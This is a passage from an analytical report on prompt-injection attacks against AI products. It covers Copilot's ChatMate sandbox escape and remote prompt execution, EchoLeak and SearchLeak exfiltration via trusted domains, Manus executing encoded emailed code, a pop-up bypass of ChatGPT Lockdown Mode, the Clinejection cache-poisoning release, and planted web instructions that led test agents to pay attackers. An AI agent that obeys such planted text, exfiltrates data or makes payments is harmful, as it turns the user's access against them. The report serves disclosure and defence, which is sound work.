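Then he realised that the connection also worked in the other direction. The attacker could send text to the node, which passed it into the sandbox, and Copilot received it as the output of the program it had just run. Hidden instructions in the original document told Copilot to treat that output as further instructions and to return the results by the same route. The attacker could therefore type a request and have Copilot carry it out with the victim's access to mail, files, calendar and chats. The attacker could then read the reply and type another request,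 until the conversation reached its maximum number of turns.

Rubrik Zero Labs call this "remote prompt execution" and acknowledge that Reprompt, an earlier attack by the security company Varonis, used a closely related loop. Reprompt relied on an internet feature that Microsoft had deliberately given Copilot, whereas ChatMate had to break out of the sandbox to create its own connection.

### How a document reached a flaw in a server

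Lahav lists five flaws, two in the sandbox product and three in the runtime service, and none in a language model. The sandbox product's flaws were the file permission and a network arrangement that exposed the node's services to the sandbox. The runtime service lacked authentication, did not confine file locations to the intended folder, and allowed a name to add extra lines to a configuration file. This last flaw is closely related to SQL injection and has a similar fix.

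Microsoft's advisory of 9 June 2026, *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, does not mention Copilot. AKS is Microsoft's service for running containers across many servers, and it uses the same runtime. The advisory describes the attacker as someone who can run an untrusted container that shares the node's network. It rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and classes the attack as local, meaning the attacker must already have some access to the system.

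In ordinary cloud hosting, this attacker would be a customer, or an intruder who had already broken into a customer's application. Copilot runs programs that its model writes, and what the model writes depends on the text it reads. This made the group of possible attackers much larger, because anyone who could get Copilot to read a document could get code into a container on the node. A severity score for the runtime flaw alone can't reflect this, because the extra exposure came from Copilot, a separate product.

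Lahav reported the flaws on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the file permission on 19 March and the escape to the node in mid-April, and paid a $48,000 bounty. Microsoft said customers who run their own AKS nodes also had to install an updated node image. Lahav presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August and at CODE BLUE in November.

The fixes on Lahav's list closed the way out of the sandbox, but none of them concerns the hidden instructions or the safety check he bypassed. Microsoft may have addressed those too. If it did not, a document could still make Copilot run an attacker's code, but the attacker would need another way out of the sandbox.

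The evidence for ChatMate also has limits. Lahav recorded his demonstration after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, so he had to simulate the internet connection to the attacker, although he says everything else was real. Microsoft's advisory records no exploitation. Unlike EchoLeak, the demonstration was not zero-click, because the victim had to upload the document and ask Copilot to work on it. Rubrik Zero Labs argue that an email like EchoLeak's could have started the same chain, which seems plausible, but they did not demonstrate it.

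*Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026), Rubrik's summary for executives, describes the attack as "relatively easy to do". That may be true of using the finished tool, but building it was hard enough that Lahav gave up for about a month.

### Disclosure and execution

An attacker using EchoLeak had to write all the instructions before sending the email. They requested the most sensitive material in the prompt and left the selection to the model. If the user had asked Copilot about the canteen menu, the attacker might have received something worthless and could not have asked again in that conversation. ChatMate let the attacker make further requests based on earlier answers, such as asking for a contract after learning of a merger.

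The two attacks also call for different repairs. After EchoLeak, Microsoft had to close the paths by which an answer could send data to an attacker. ChatMate would have exposed an organisation to the same leak and also given the attacker control of a Microsoft server. Blocking suspicious links in answers would not remove the attacker from that server, and even rebuilding it would not recover the leaked data.

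However, ChatMate did not reach other customers' containers. Lahav looked for them on the node and found none, so Azure's separation between customers held. He also did not show the attacker changing the victim's mail or documents. According to Microsoft (2025), Copilot in Outlook could draft a message but left the user to approve and send it. A rule like that can prevent some operations even after an attacker controls the model's instructions.

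### When layers multiply protection

Microsoft recommends using many defences together. Its developer guide, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, claims that layers "significantly reduce the likelihood" of a successful attack by catching it at several stages, but gives no measurements to support this. The usual argument for layers is that if each of three misses one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three.

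The calculation is valid only if the misses really are unrelated. Write F₁ for the event that the first layer fails, F₂ for the second and F₃ for the third. The probability that all three fail is

P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁ and F₂)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The second term is the chance that the second layer fails against attacks that have already beaten the first. If the same weakness lets an attack past both, this chance may be close to 1, and the second layer contributes almost nothing.

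Suppose there is a 5% chance that all the layers depend on the same false assumption and fail together. Otherwise, each layer independently misses one attack in ten. With three layers, the overall failure rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. With six layers, it is still about 5.0%. These figures are invented, but they show why adding defences may hardly improve security.

The link and image protections that EchoLeak bypassed relied on the same filter, so one gap in the link formats it recognised defeated both. The source references had a similar weakness. They were supposed to help a user notice if the model had used a suspicious email, but the same model controlled whether that email was mentioned, so an email that misled the model was likely to defeat this safeguard too.

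The content security policy ran in the browser, independently of the model and the link filter, and stopped the attack after both had failed. To get past it, the researchers had to search the permitted domains for a service that would relay a request. The first they found, in SharePoint, required the victim to accept an invitation, which would have made the attack much less practical. The policy made their work harder until they found the service in Teams.

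ChatMate's layers shared the assumption that hostile code would stay away from the node and its services. Microsoft blocked the sandbox from the internet but let the node connect, and the runtime service did not authenticate its callers. Those decisions are reasonable if only Microsoft's software runs on the node and only trusted software can reach the service. When the sandbox's network arrangement broke that assumption, the attacker gained control of the node and its internet connection together.

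Multiplying the layers' failure rates also gives a poor estimate of the risk when the attacker can practise. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The link filter and the browser rule were deterministic, and both did what their code specified. But a fixed rule with a gap misses the same attack every time, rather than at random. Lahav worked out each stage on his own Copilot account and a rented copy of the sandbox before combining them. Against an attacker who has prepared this way, the chance that the layers fail depends on whether a route through all of them exists and whether the attacker has found it.

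Neither case shows that layered defences are useless, since less skilled attackers may well give up at the first or second obstacle. The cases also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because researchers publish the attacks that get through. If Copilot's classifier blocked someone's email, or their code never got out of the sandbox, they probably didn't give a conference talk about it.

A year after EchoLeak, an attack called SearchLeak offered some evidence on whether Microsoft had corrected the underlying assumption or only the one service. Varonis disclosed it on 15 June 2026, shortly after Microsoft had patched it, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. The victim had to click a link, which opened Copilot with the attacker's request already in it. Copilot made its answers safe to display only once they were complete, but the browser began loading an image before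 then, according to *Помилка Microsoft змусила Copilot довіряти хакерам*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна. The image request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the list of trusted addresses and passed the data to the attacker.

Bing relayed the stolen data, as Teams had in EchoLeak. In 2025, Ravia had published the full list of domains that Copilot's page trusted, including Bing's. In July of that year, Microsoft wrote that it responds to each report by fixing the specific issue and looking for variants. Whatever that search covered after EchoLeak, it did not stop a second trusted service from relaying stolen data. In December 2026, Antipov, in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reported three more zero-click flaws in Copilot, under the name ReLeak.

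A new layer of defence is more useful if it would still work after the existing ones had failed. One of Reddy and Gujral's proposals, a "hard separation" between outside content and the rest of the prompt, would not work in that case, because the tags and warnings they suggest are a prompt-level defence, which fails if the model follows the email's instructions anyway.

They also propose access rules based on where content came from. For example, Copilot's software might refuse to load any remote image in an answer that drew on an email from outside the organisation, whichever domain the image came from. This rule would not depend on detecting the attack's wording or on a list of the Microsoft services that relay requests. It would require an accurate record of which messages came from outside, and it would block some legitimate images. A stricter rule that stopped Copilot from using outside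 email and internal documents together would also prevent it from comparing a supplier's quote with last year's contract.

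## Manus and ChatGPT Lockdown Mode: a late warning and a gap in a restriction

Copilot's classifier missed EchoLeak's email. Manus, an AI agent that can read its owner's Gmail, detected a hostile email, but in one test it gave the warning only after the attacker's code had run. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode switched off features that an attacker could use to extract data, so it did not depend on detecting the attack. Researchers still found a way to extract data through a feature that stayed on.

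### The email that Manus flagged too late

Butterfly Effect, a Chinese startup headquartered in Singapore, developed Manus to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Manus runs code on a server and connects to outside services. *Manus Agent Security Risks*, a rating by the security company Adversa AI, says a successful attack could do a lot of damage because Manus has root-level code execution and unrestricted networking. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier attack in which a planted instruction made Manus open an internal development server to the internet and give the attacker the server's password. The tool that opened the server did not ask a person to confirm.

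Researchers at Salt Labs, part of the company Salt Security, later tested the Gmail connection. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes their findings. They first sent an email with a hidden instruction, which Manus identified as malicious and reported to the owner. The attack failed, but the researchers noticed that Manus had started to follow the instruction and stopped only because a security mechanism recognised the action as dangerous. So Manus treated text in an email as something to act on by default. The researchers wondered what it would do if the mechanism did not recognise an action as dangerous.

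They tried several disguises before an encoded instruction worked. Manus appeared to be decoding the email to display it, but the decoding step ran the attacker's code on the server. Manus then warned its owner about the email.

The code was a basic statement that produced a visible result. Salt Labs described this as arbitrary code execution, which is a fair inference, since an interpreter that runs one statement will usually run others. But TechRadar reports no theft of mail or credentials, no access to other users' data, and no success rate. The attack worked only if the owner had connected Gmail and the agent then processed the email. That setup may be fairly common. TechRadar cites a Menlo report in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, and 20% to financial accounts.

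Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and said the technique no longer works. It is unclear what changed. Manus may now block the execution of anything that arrives by email, or it may only recognise this particular encoding, in which case another disguise could succeed.

### Where a check has to stand

A filter that screens an email before the model reads it can keep an attack out entirely, but only if it recognises the attack. The last chance to prevent an operation comes in the agent loop, after the model requests a tool call and before the call runs. A check at that point can examine the actual tool and arguments, whatever the email looked like. Once the call has run, software can no longer prevent the operation, but it can still withhold the result, block further calls and alert the owner.

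The software also has to wait for the check's result before acting. Suppose a developer runs a monitor alongside the agent to avoid slowing it down. If the monitor needs half a second to identify an attack and the database deletes a table in a tenth of a second, even a perfectly accurate monitor will be too late to prevent the deletion. A warning in the agent's final answer comes even later, because the model writes that answer after it has finished calling tools.

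Late detection is more useful when there is a delay between the call and its effect. If the shop's payment service sends refunds overnight, an employee who reads a warning at noon can cancel the £900 payment. But if an attacker has already downloaded a contract, the employee can't get it back.

Even a check in the right place might have missed the encoded instruction, because the request would have looked like a routine call to decode some text, and the harmful part was unreadable until the decoding ran it. A rule based on where the text came from would not depend on reading the instruction. The software could refuse to pass text from an email to a code interpreter, or could decode such text only with a program that never executes the result. This would inconvenience an owner who wanted Manus to run a script emailed by a colleague, so the software might let the owner approve that case. Manus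 could also run the code in an environment with no internet access and no credentials, which would limit the damage unless the environment failed, as Copilot's did against ChatMate.

Developers can't always install such a check themselves. Arcjet, which sells security tools for agents, compares two Anthropic products in its *Claude Managed Agents security guide*. With the Claude Agent SDK, the agent loop runs on the developer's machine, and the developer can add a hook, which is code that runs before a tool call and can refuse it. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs both the loop and the built-in tools. The developer's application can't refuse a call to those tools before it runs, so the developer has to rely on any checks Anthropic may have.

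A tester could have found the Manus fault before release by checking the server instead of the warnings. They would email Manus a harmless instruction to create an empty file, then look for the file on the server. If the file exists, Manus has failed the test, even if it warned the owner. The tester would then switch the detector off and send the plainest version of the instruction again. Salt Labs' first result suggests that Manus would have failed this second test too, since only the detector had stopped it from following the instruction. The second test would have revealed the weakness without anyone having to disguise the instruction.

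### What Lockdown Mode removed

OpenAI took a different approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive information. OpenAI released it on enterprise, education and healthcare plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the mode "deterministically disables" features an attacker could use to extract data, which means they are off whether or not any software suspects an attack.

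Lockdown Mode targets the final stage of data theft, when information leaves ChatGPT, according to an OpenAI help page quoted by Willison (2026). It does not try to keep hostile text away from the model, so a planted instruction in an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong. Of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, the user keeps the private data and the untrusted content but gives up external communication.

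Mint's *Why OpenAI is disabling ChatGPT web access to fight prompt injection attacks* lists the features that Lockdown Mode restricts or disables. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so a request with stolen data in its address never reaches an attacker's server. Deep Research, which compiles long reports from the web, and Agent Mode are unavailable. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis or show images in its standard answers, and code written in its Canvas editor has no network access. On personal accounts and self-serve business accounts, the mode also blocks live connections to other services and any changes ChatGPT could make through them. Administrators of managed workspaces can choose which apps and actions stay available, so the protection there depends partly on their choices.

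Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity would call these restrictions hard boundaries, a category close to Microsoft's deterministic defences. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, Zenity warned that such boundaries reduce functionality and that vendors often relax them under competitive pressure. OpenAI addressed the loss of functionality by making Lockdown Mode optional. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the mode was not for everyone but was worth the trade-off for people at higher risk. Willison approved of the design, but inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attempt at data theft.

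### The pop-up that escaped the restriction

If a user asks ChatGPT for a web page, it can show a working preview in the conversation. Mint's list of disabled features does not include previews. Running a page's code is risky, so OpenAI placed the preview in a sandbox that blocked its access to ChatGPT's cookies and stored data. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, the sandbox also asked for the user's approval before the page contacted an outside server.

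Code in the preview could contact an attacker's server by opening a pop-up window, which was free of the sandbox's restrictions. Eli Smadja, head of research at the security company Check Point, explained in The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) that ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts by the preview to open a new window. But the interception covered only one part of the preview. Code in another part could still open a window in the normal way, because the sandbox's settings permitted pop-ups and let them open outside the sandbox.

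The flawed database server from Anthropic's reference code had a similar weakness. It tried to restrict an account that had write permission, just as ChatGPT tried to restrict a preview that had permission to open windows. In both cases, an attacker who got around the restriction could still use the permission.

Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point discovered the flaw, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*. The most serious demonstration used a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. While a user chatted with the researchers' malicious GPT, it sent the messages to a server without any visible sign. This worked without a click only in ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop application, which let a page open a window on its own. In a browser, the user had to open the preview, according to *Личные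 данные пользователей ChatGPT могли утекать даже без их участия*, from the Russian outlet iXBT.

Check Point also used the pop-up to display a fake ChatGPT update. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the victim would still have had to click to download the malware. Another demonstration led to a fake login page, which would help an attacker only if the victim typed in a password.

The main demonstration is an unusual example of prompt injection because the attacker was the custom GPT's developer and wrote the instructions the model followed. Check Point said an attack could also start from a malicious prompt or a shared chat. An instruction planted in an uploaded document might also work, because the flaw concerned what the model's output could do once ChatGPT displayed it. However, the published accounts of the no-click theft describe only the custom GPT.

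OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September 2026 that it had removed the sandbox permissions behind the flaw. Check Point retested its method, found that it no longer worked, and published the research in November. Removing the permissions is a more convincing repair than improving the interception would have been, because without a permission the browser refuses the request whichever part of the page makes it. InfoCom points out that the research does not document any mass theft of real conversations. Check Point demonstrated the theft of messages from a conversation with the malicious GPT, which is less than the access to a user's "entire chat history" mentioned in a TechRadar headline.

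### Incomplete coverage

A restriction can perfectly block every route it governs and still leave data exposed if the data can leave the conversation by one other route. "Deterministic" describes how reliably each block works, not whether the blocks cover every route.

A list of features is a poor guide to R because many features that aren't network features can still send data. OpenAI promised that no live requests from browsing would leave its controlled network. The preview ran in the user's browser or desktop application, which has its own internet connection, so limits on OpenAI's servers could not stop it from sending data. OpenAI had evidently considered this kind of route, since Lockdown Mode also turned off images, which EchoLeak had exploited a year earlier.

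Researchers found other gaps in ChatGPT's isolation in 2026. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a path to the internet from the supposedly isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. In September, InfoCom's *Έρευνα της Check Point αποκαλύπτει κρυφό κανάλι στο ChatGPT* (2026) reported a hidden channel between different users' code environments, which ran through an internal service they shared. Check Point used it to make a victim's ChatGPT retrieve information from a connected Gmail account and pass it to the attacker, while the victim's conversation looked normal. A defender monitoring only internet connections could have missed this channel.

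The preview had a second flaw. The Hacker News reported that, a week before Check Point's November disclosure, Parameter Labs showed how an attacker could use a shared ChatGPT link to take over a visitor's account after one click on a preview. The attack's code ran with the victim's logged-in session and could send requests to ChatGPT's backend as the victim. Check Point said the two flaws were different, although they affected the same component. Blocking outbound connections would not be enough to stop the second, because the attacker's requests went to ChatGPT itself.

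Anyone testing a mode like this before release should assume that the attacker already controls everything the model writes. The tester can then skip the injection and supply the hostile output directly. With the mode on, they would try to send a marked piece of text to their own server from every part of ChatGPT that displays content or runs code, in the browser and in each application. The mode passes if the server receives nothing. Testing only the browser would have missed the no-click version of Check Point's attack, which depended on the old desktop application.

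Such a test can still miss a route that the tester doesn't think to try. Somebody who tested pop-ups in the obvious way would have seen ChatGPT block the window and might have recorded a pass. Reviewing the sandbox's settings would have been more reliable here, because they listed the permission to open windows beyond the sandbox, and a reviewer could have asked why a preview with no outside access needed it.

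Perplexity had the security firm Trail of Bits review and attack Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, before launching it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the work. The firm began with threat modelling, working out what data and authority the browser had and how an attacker could reach them, and then tried injections against it. In one test, planted web pages made the agent open the user's Gmail and submit the contents to an address standing in for an attacker's. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the approach helped the company find and close these gaps before launch.

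## The Cline release and web pages aimed at agents: attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out the attacks on Copilot, Manus and ChatGPT, and the published accounts identify no victims. In February 2026, however, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular AI coding tool, and other people's computers downloaded it about 4,000 times. Many accounts attribute the release to prompt injection and call the affair "Clinejection". That attribution is probably right, but part of the chain from the injection to the release is inferred.

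### What the triage agent could reach

Cline's maintainers develop it in public on GitHub, where anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report. On 21 December 2025, they added an agent that used Anthropic's Claude to analyse and respond to each new issue. The software pasted the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, confirms that the agent could run shell commands, the commands a person can type at a terminal. A stranger could therefore put an instruction in a title and have the agent carry it out on the machine where it ran.

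Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, tested it on a copy of the repository and described the results in *Clinejection*. Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made.

The agent's permissions looked narrow. Its GitHub credential let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. The only other secret it could directly reach was its API key for Claude. However, the agent ran on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a repository. Jobs on the main branch share a cache of software components, so that each job doesn't have to download them again. Another of these jobs built and published a preview version of Cline every night. Code running in the agent's triage job could replace the cached components with altered ones. The nightly job would then load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing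 credentials.

Those three credentials were tokens for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool, and for Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute its extension for code editors. Khan explained that a thief could use them to publish production releases, even though they belonged to the nightly job, which published previews. The two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher and npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release.

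Cline told him that production releases had needed a maintainer's approval, which reduced the exposure. But that approval was part of Cline's own release process, and anyone with the npm token could publish without going through it.

### From the issue to the release

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He tried to reach Cline three more times and got no substantive reply, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its tokens, but its staff deleted the wrong npm token. They checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

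Early on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous version, but the installer also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The security advisory reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) likewise attributes the release to a compromised npm token.

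Nobody has published a count of installations. The figure of roughly 4,000 downloads comes from the security company StepSecurity, as quoted in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Package downloads can come from automated systems as well as people. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so at least some of the downloads had the intended effect.

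The impact on users was low, as Rizwan says, but that was because of what the publisher chose to add. The same token would have let them add a program that stole passwords.

The best evidence that the attacker used prompt injection comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Michael Bargury of Zenity, working with an AI tool, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account with a name that imitated one of GitHub's own had filed the issue on 28 January, with an injection in the title that closely resembled Khan's tests. Five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Khan had left his test copy public, and Bargury thinks the attacker found the technique there well before the disclosure on 9 February.

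| Link in the chain | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An issue could make the triage agent run a stranger's code | Established | Cline's own account; tests on a copy |
| Somebody filed an issue containing such an injection | Established | The archived issue of 28 January |
| The agent carried out that injection | Inferred | No published log of the job |
| The attacker altered the shared cache | Likely | Unusual failures in nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February |
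| The nightly job exposed the npm token to the attacker | Inferred | Cline confirms the exposure but not the theft by this route |
| Somebody used the token to publish version 2.3.0 | Established | Cline's own account; the security advisory |
| The same person filed the issue and published the release | Inferred | Timing and a shared target |

The failures in the nightly jobs showed a distinctive trace of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had released publicly. He still wrote that it was unclear whether the attacker had got in through the triage agent, though he considered that the most obvious path. Rizwan explains what an attacker "could" have done with an issue and then says that a third party used the token, but doesn't say how they got it.

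Bargury is more confident, but he says the account compromised the credentials at the moment it opened the issue. The nightly job ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, so by this route the attacker would have had to wait at least 22 hours for the tokens. His report is also inconsistent about whether he recovered any of the attacker's deleted code, which might have shown what the agent was supposed to run.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after the disclosure. That wording can't be right, because Cline had already removed the agent and the actor needed only the token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Prompt injection is the best explanation, since the dates fit and no source proposes another route. The log of the triage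 job from 28 January could show whether the agent followed the injected instructions.

### Why a build system is a sensitive backend

A build system turns source code into the package that users install, and it often holds the credentials for publishing that package. An unintended operation there can affect people who have never heard of the agent. The refund agent's mistake costs one shop £900, but a malicious update to Cline's editor extension would have run with the full permissions of each developer who installed it. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs.

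Unlike the builders of TrendAI's ticket agent, Cline's maintainers had kept their agent's permissions narrow, but those permissions did not cover the cache. Somebody who reviewed only the permissions might well have approved them. To find the route to the publishing tokens, a reviewer would have had to list every place the triage job could write to, then every other job that read from those places. Rizwan concluded that giving a language model a shell while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". David C's advice to designers is based on the same assumption.

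Khan recommended taking away the agent's shell and its ability to edit files, and stopping publishing jobs from loading anything from the cache, which would add a few minutes to build time. The cache measure protects the tokens from this attack even if the model follows injected instructions and a stranger gains complete control of the triage job. Cline adopted the cache measure and removed the triage agent altogether.

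Cline also got rid of its permanent npm token. Its publishing job now proves its identity to npm for each release, so there is no stored token for an attacker to steal and use later. An attacker whose code ran inside the publishing job could still publish from there, so Cline still has to keep untrusted files out of the job.

### Instructions planted on the open web

The Cline attack targeted a particular project, but other people put instructions on websites for any agent that visits. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for such text in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software first looked for phrases common in injections. Gemini, Google's language model, then classified each suspicious passage by purpose, and people checked the results.

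Most of what the first stage found was harmless, because articles about prompt injection are full of examples. For example, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens one report by telling AI agents not to obey the examples below, which is itself an instruction to any agent that reads the page.

Most of the injections Google found were pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, guidance for AI summaries, or efforts to keep agents away. One was designed to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number were designed to steal data, and some to delete the files on a visitor's computer. Google thought the deletion example was unlikely to work and found little sign of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

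The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots, which can differ by as much as half. The scan only counted pages, so it can't show whether any agent followed the instructions on them.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* made the stronger claim in March 2026 that attackers were already using web-based injection in real attacks. Its main example was a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, which contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy a subscription or delete a database.

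Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working advertisement checker. It graded attacks by what the attacker wanted, because defenders have little information about which injections succeed. A hidden instruction to delete an agent's database therefore received the highest grade, "critical", regardless of how likely an agent was to obey it.

Researchers at the security company Forcepoint also searched live websites, and Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten examples. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

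### The three-dollar licence

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, documented two campaigns and listed 11 domains. The first campaign used a website disguised as documentation for programming software. Hidden text told agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, payable by card or in cryptocurrency. Pages on GitHub connected ten of the domains to this campaign.

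The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested. Zscaler suggests these payments came from earlier attacks. No agent is known to have paid outside a test.

Zscaler's researchers tested whether an agent would pay by building one with a web browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and running it with 26 different models. No real money was at stake. Four models paid (two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Zscaler does not say how many times it ran each model, so four out of 26 is only the share of models that paid at least once and should not be read as an attack success rate.

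The test also doesn't show how much the hidden text mattered. The visible page asked human developers for the same payment, and an agent might have acted on that request alone. Running the agent on the page without the hidden text would have tested this. Either way, requiring the user to approve each new payee would help, whereas a spending limit would do little against a $3 charge.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct models to treat the fake site as the real one. No model accepted the fake when the researchers also supplied the genuine site. When they didn't, GPT-5.4 accepted it in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. The models misidentified the site but performed no backend operation, although such a mistake could send a user to a fraudulent page.

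Zscaler described its results as "measurable real-world impact", although they came from tests in a sandbox. Mascellino (2026) made clear in a press report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, that the payments happened in Zscaler's own tests. But the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says that the attackers caused unauthorised payments and financial losses. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone who counts incidents from that database would count this one as real harm, which Zscaler's evidence does not support.

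### Tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell software that writes injections. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 30 July 2026) covered Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, which described advertisements on closed forums. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month. The products generated emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, and the examples were designed to steal spreadsheets, financial data and passwords.

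The calendar tool exploits software that adds an invitation to someone's calendar before they accept it. An assistant that summarises the week's meetings may then read the attacker's text without the person having opened anything. The PDF tool looks less convincing because it put its instruction in a part of the file that, as Proofpoint acknowledged, an agent might never process.

Proofpoint called the tools experimental and gave no number of sellers, buyers or victims. An advertisement shows that the seller expects customers, but not that the product works. Underhill (2026) still noted in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, dated 5 November, that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation.

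### Memory poisoning

Some assistants keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or a supplier's bank details. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false claim or an instruction into those notes, often through an email or web page that the assistant reads. The assistant may act on the false claim or instruction weeks later, in an unrelated conversation. Memory poisoning resembles stored injection, except that the assistant has saved the text in its own notes as fact.

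In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that memory poisoning was still mainly a research demonstration as of November 2026. He recommends that every saved item be stored with its source and date, and that unverified items expire. He adds that testing an assistant in a single session reveals little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memory.

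IT Pro contrasts this with ordinary prompt injection, which it says is a threat only during an active session. But the consequences of a planted instruction may last after the session ends, even if the instruction itself disappears. If the usual account of the Cline case is correct, the triage agent had finished with the issue about three weeks before anyone published the package.

### Rare harm or undetected harm

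This evidence may mean that attackers have tried prompt injection but seldom profit from it. One plausible reason, according to Proofpoint, is that deceiving people still works well enough. A criminal who can get an employee to hand over a password has little reason to try a planted instruction that may work on only a few models. Most of the text Google found was crude, and the one attacker who probably obtained a publishing token used it to install a harmless program.

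The evidence could also mean that defenders would miss many successful attacks. Google searched only public pages, left out most social media, and began by looking for familiar phrases. This kind of scan could not have found EchoLeak's email, which was private and read like an ordinary request to a colleague. In payment records, a $3 charge made by a user's agent looks like something the user bought.

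The Cline case gives this second reading some support. The attacker retitled the issue within minutes, and it later disappeared from GitHub. Cline's first audit, on 11 February, found no unauthorised releases, and Cline wrongly believed that it had revoked the stolen token. Outsiders could reconstruct part of the attack because GitHub activity is public and somebody had archived it, whereas a company's mailbox has no such archive. The theft became obvious only when somebody used the token to publish a package that anyone could inspect. A thief who had used the token more quietly, or never used it, might have escaped notice.

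Undetected attacks explain the lack of reported victims better for some kinds of harm than for others. A company whose customer table turns into ciphertext will notice, even if it never learns that a support ticket was the cause. Widespread destruction or large thefts of money would probably have produced a trail of unexplained incidents by now, so it is reasonable to think that these are still rare. Copied documents are harder to notice because the victim still has the originals and nothing stops working, so the lack of reported victims is only weak evidence that this kind of theft is rare.

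Companies that run agents can find this out more easily than companies that scan web pages. They could record which tool calls followed when an agent read outside text, check a sample against what the user asked for, and publish the number that were unintended. Google both runs agents and crawls the web, so it could do this for the pages its scan identified.

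## Training models to resist, and the failure rates developers publish

Salt Labs found that Manus started to follow an emailed instruction and stopped only because a detector intervened. A developer can add more detectors or train the model not to follow such instructions. Training makes these failures rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so developers report the results as failure rates, which are easy to misread.

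### What the training rewards

In each of the main methods, the developer trains the model on inputs that contain injections by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The methods differ in their training signal, the quantity that the adjustment is meant to increase.

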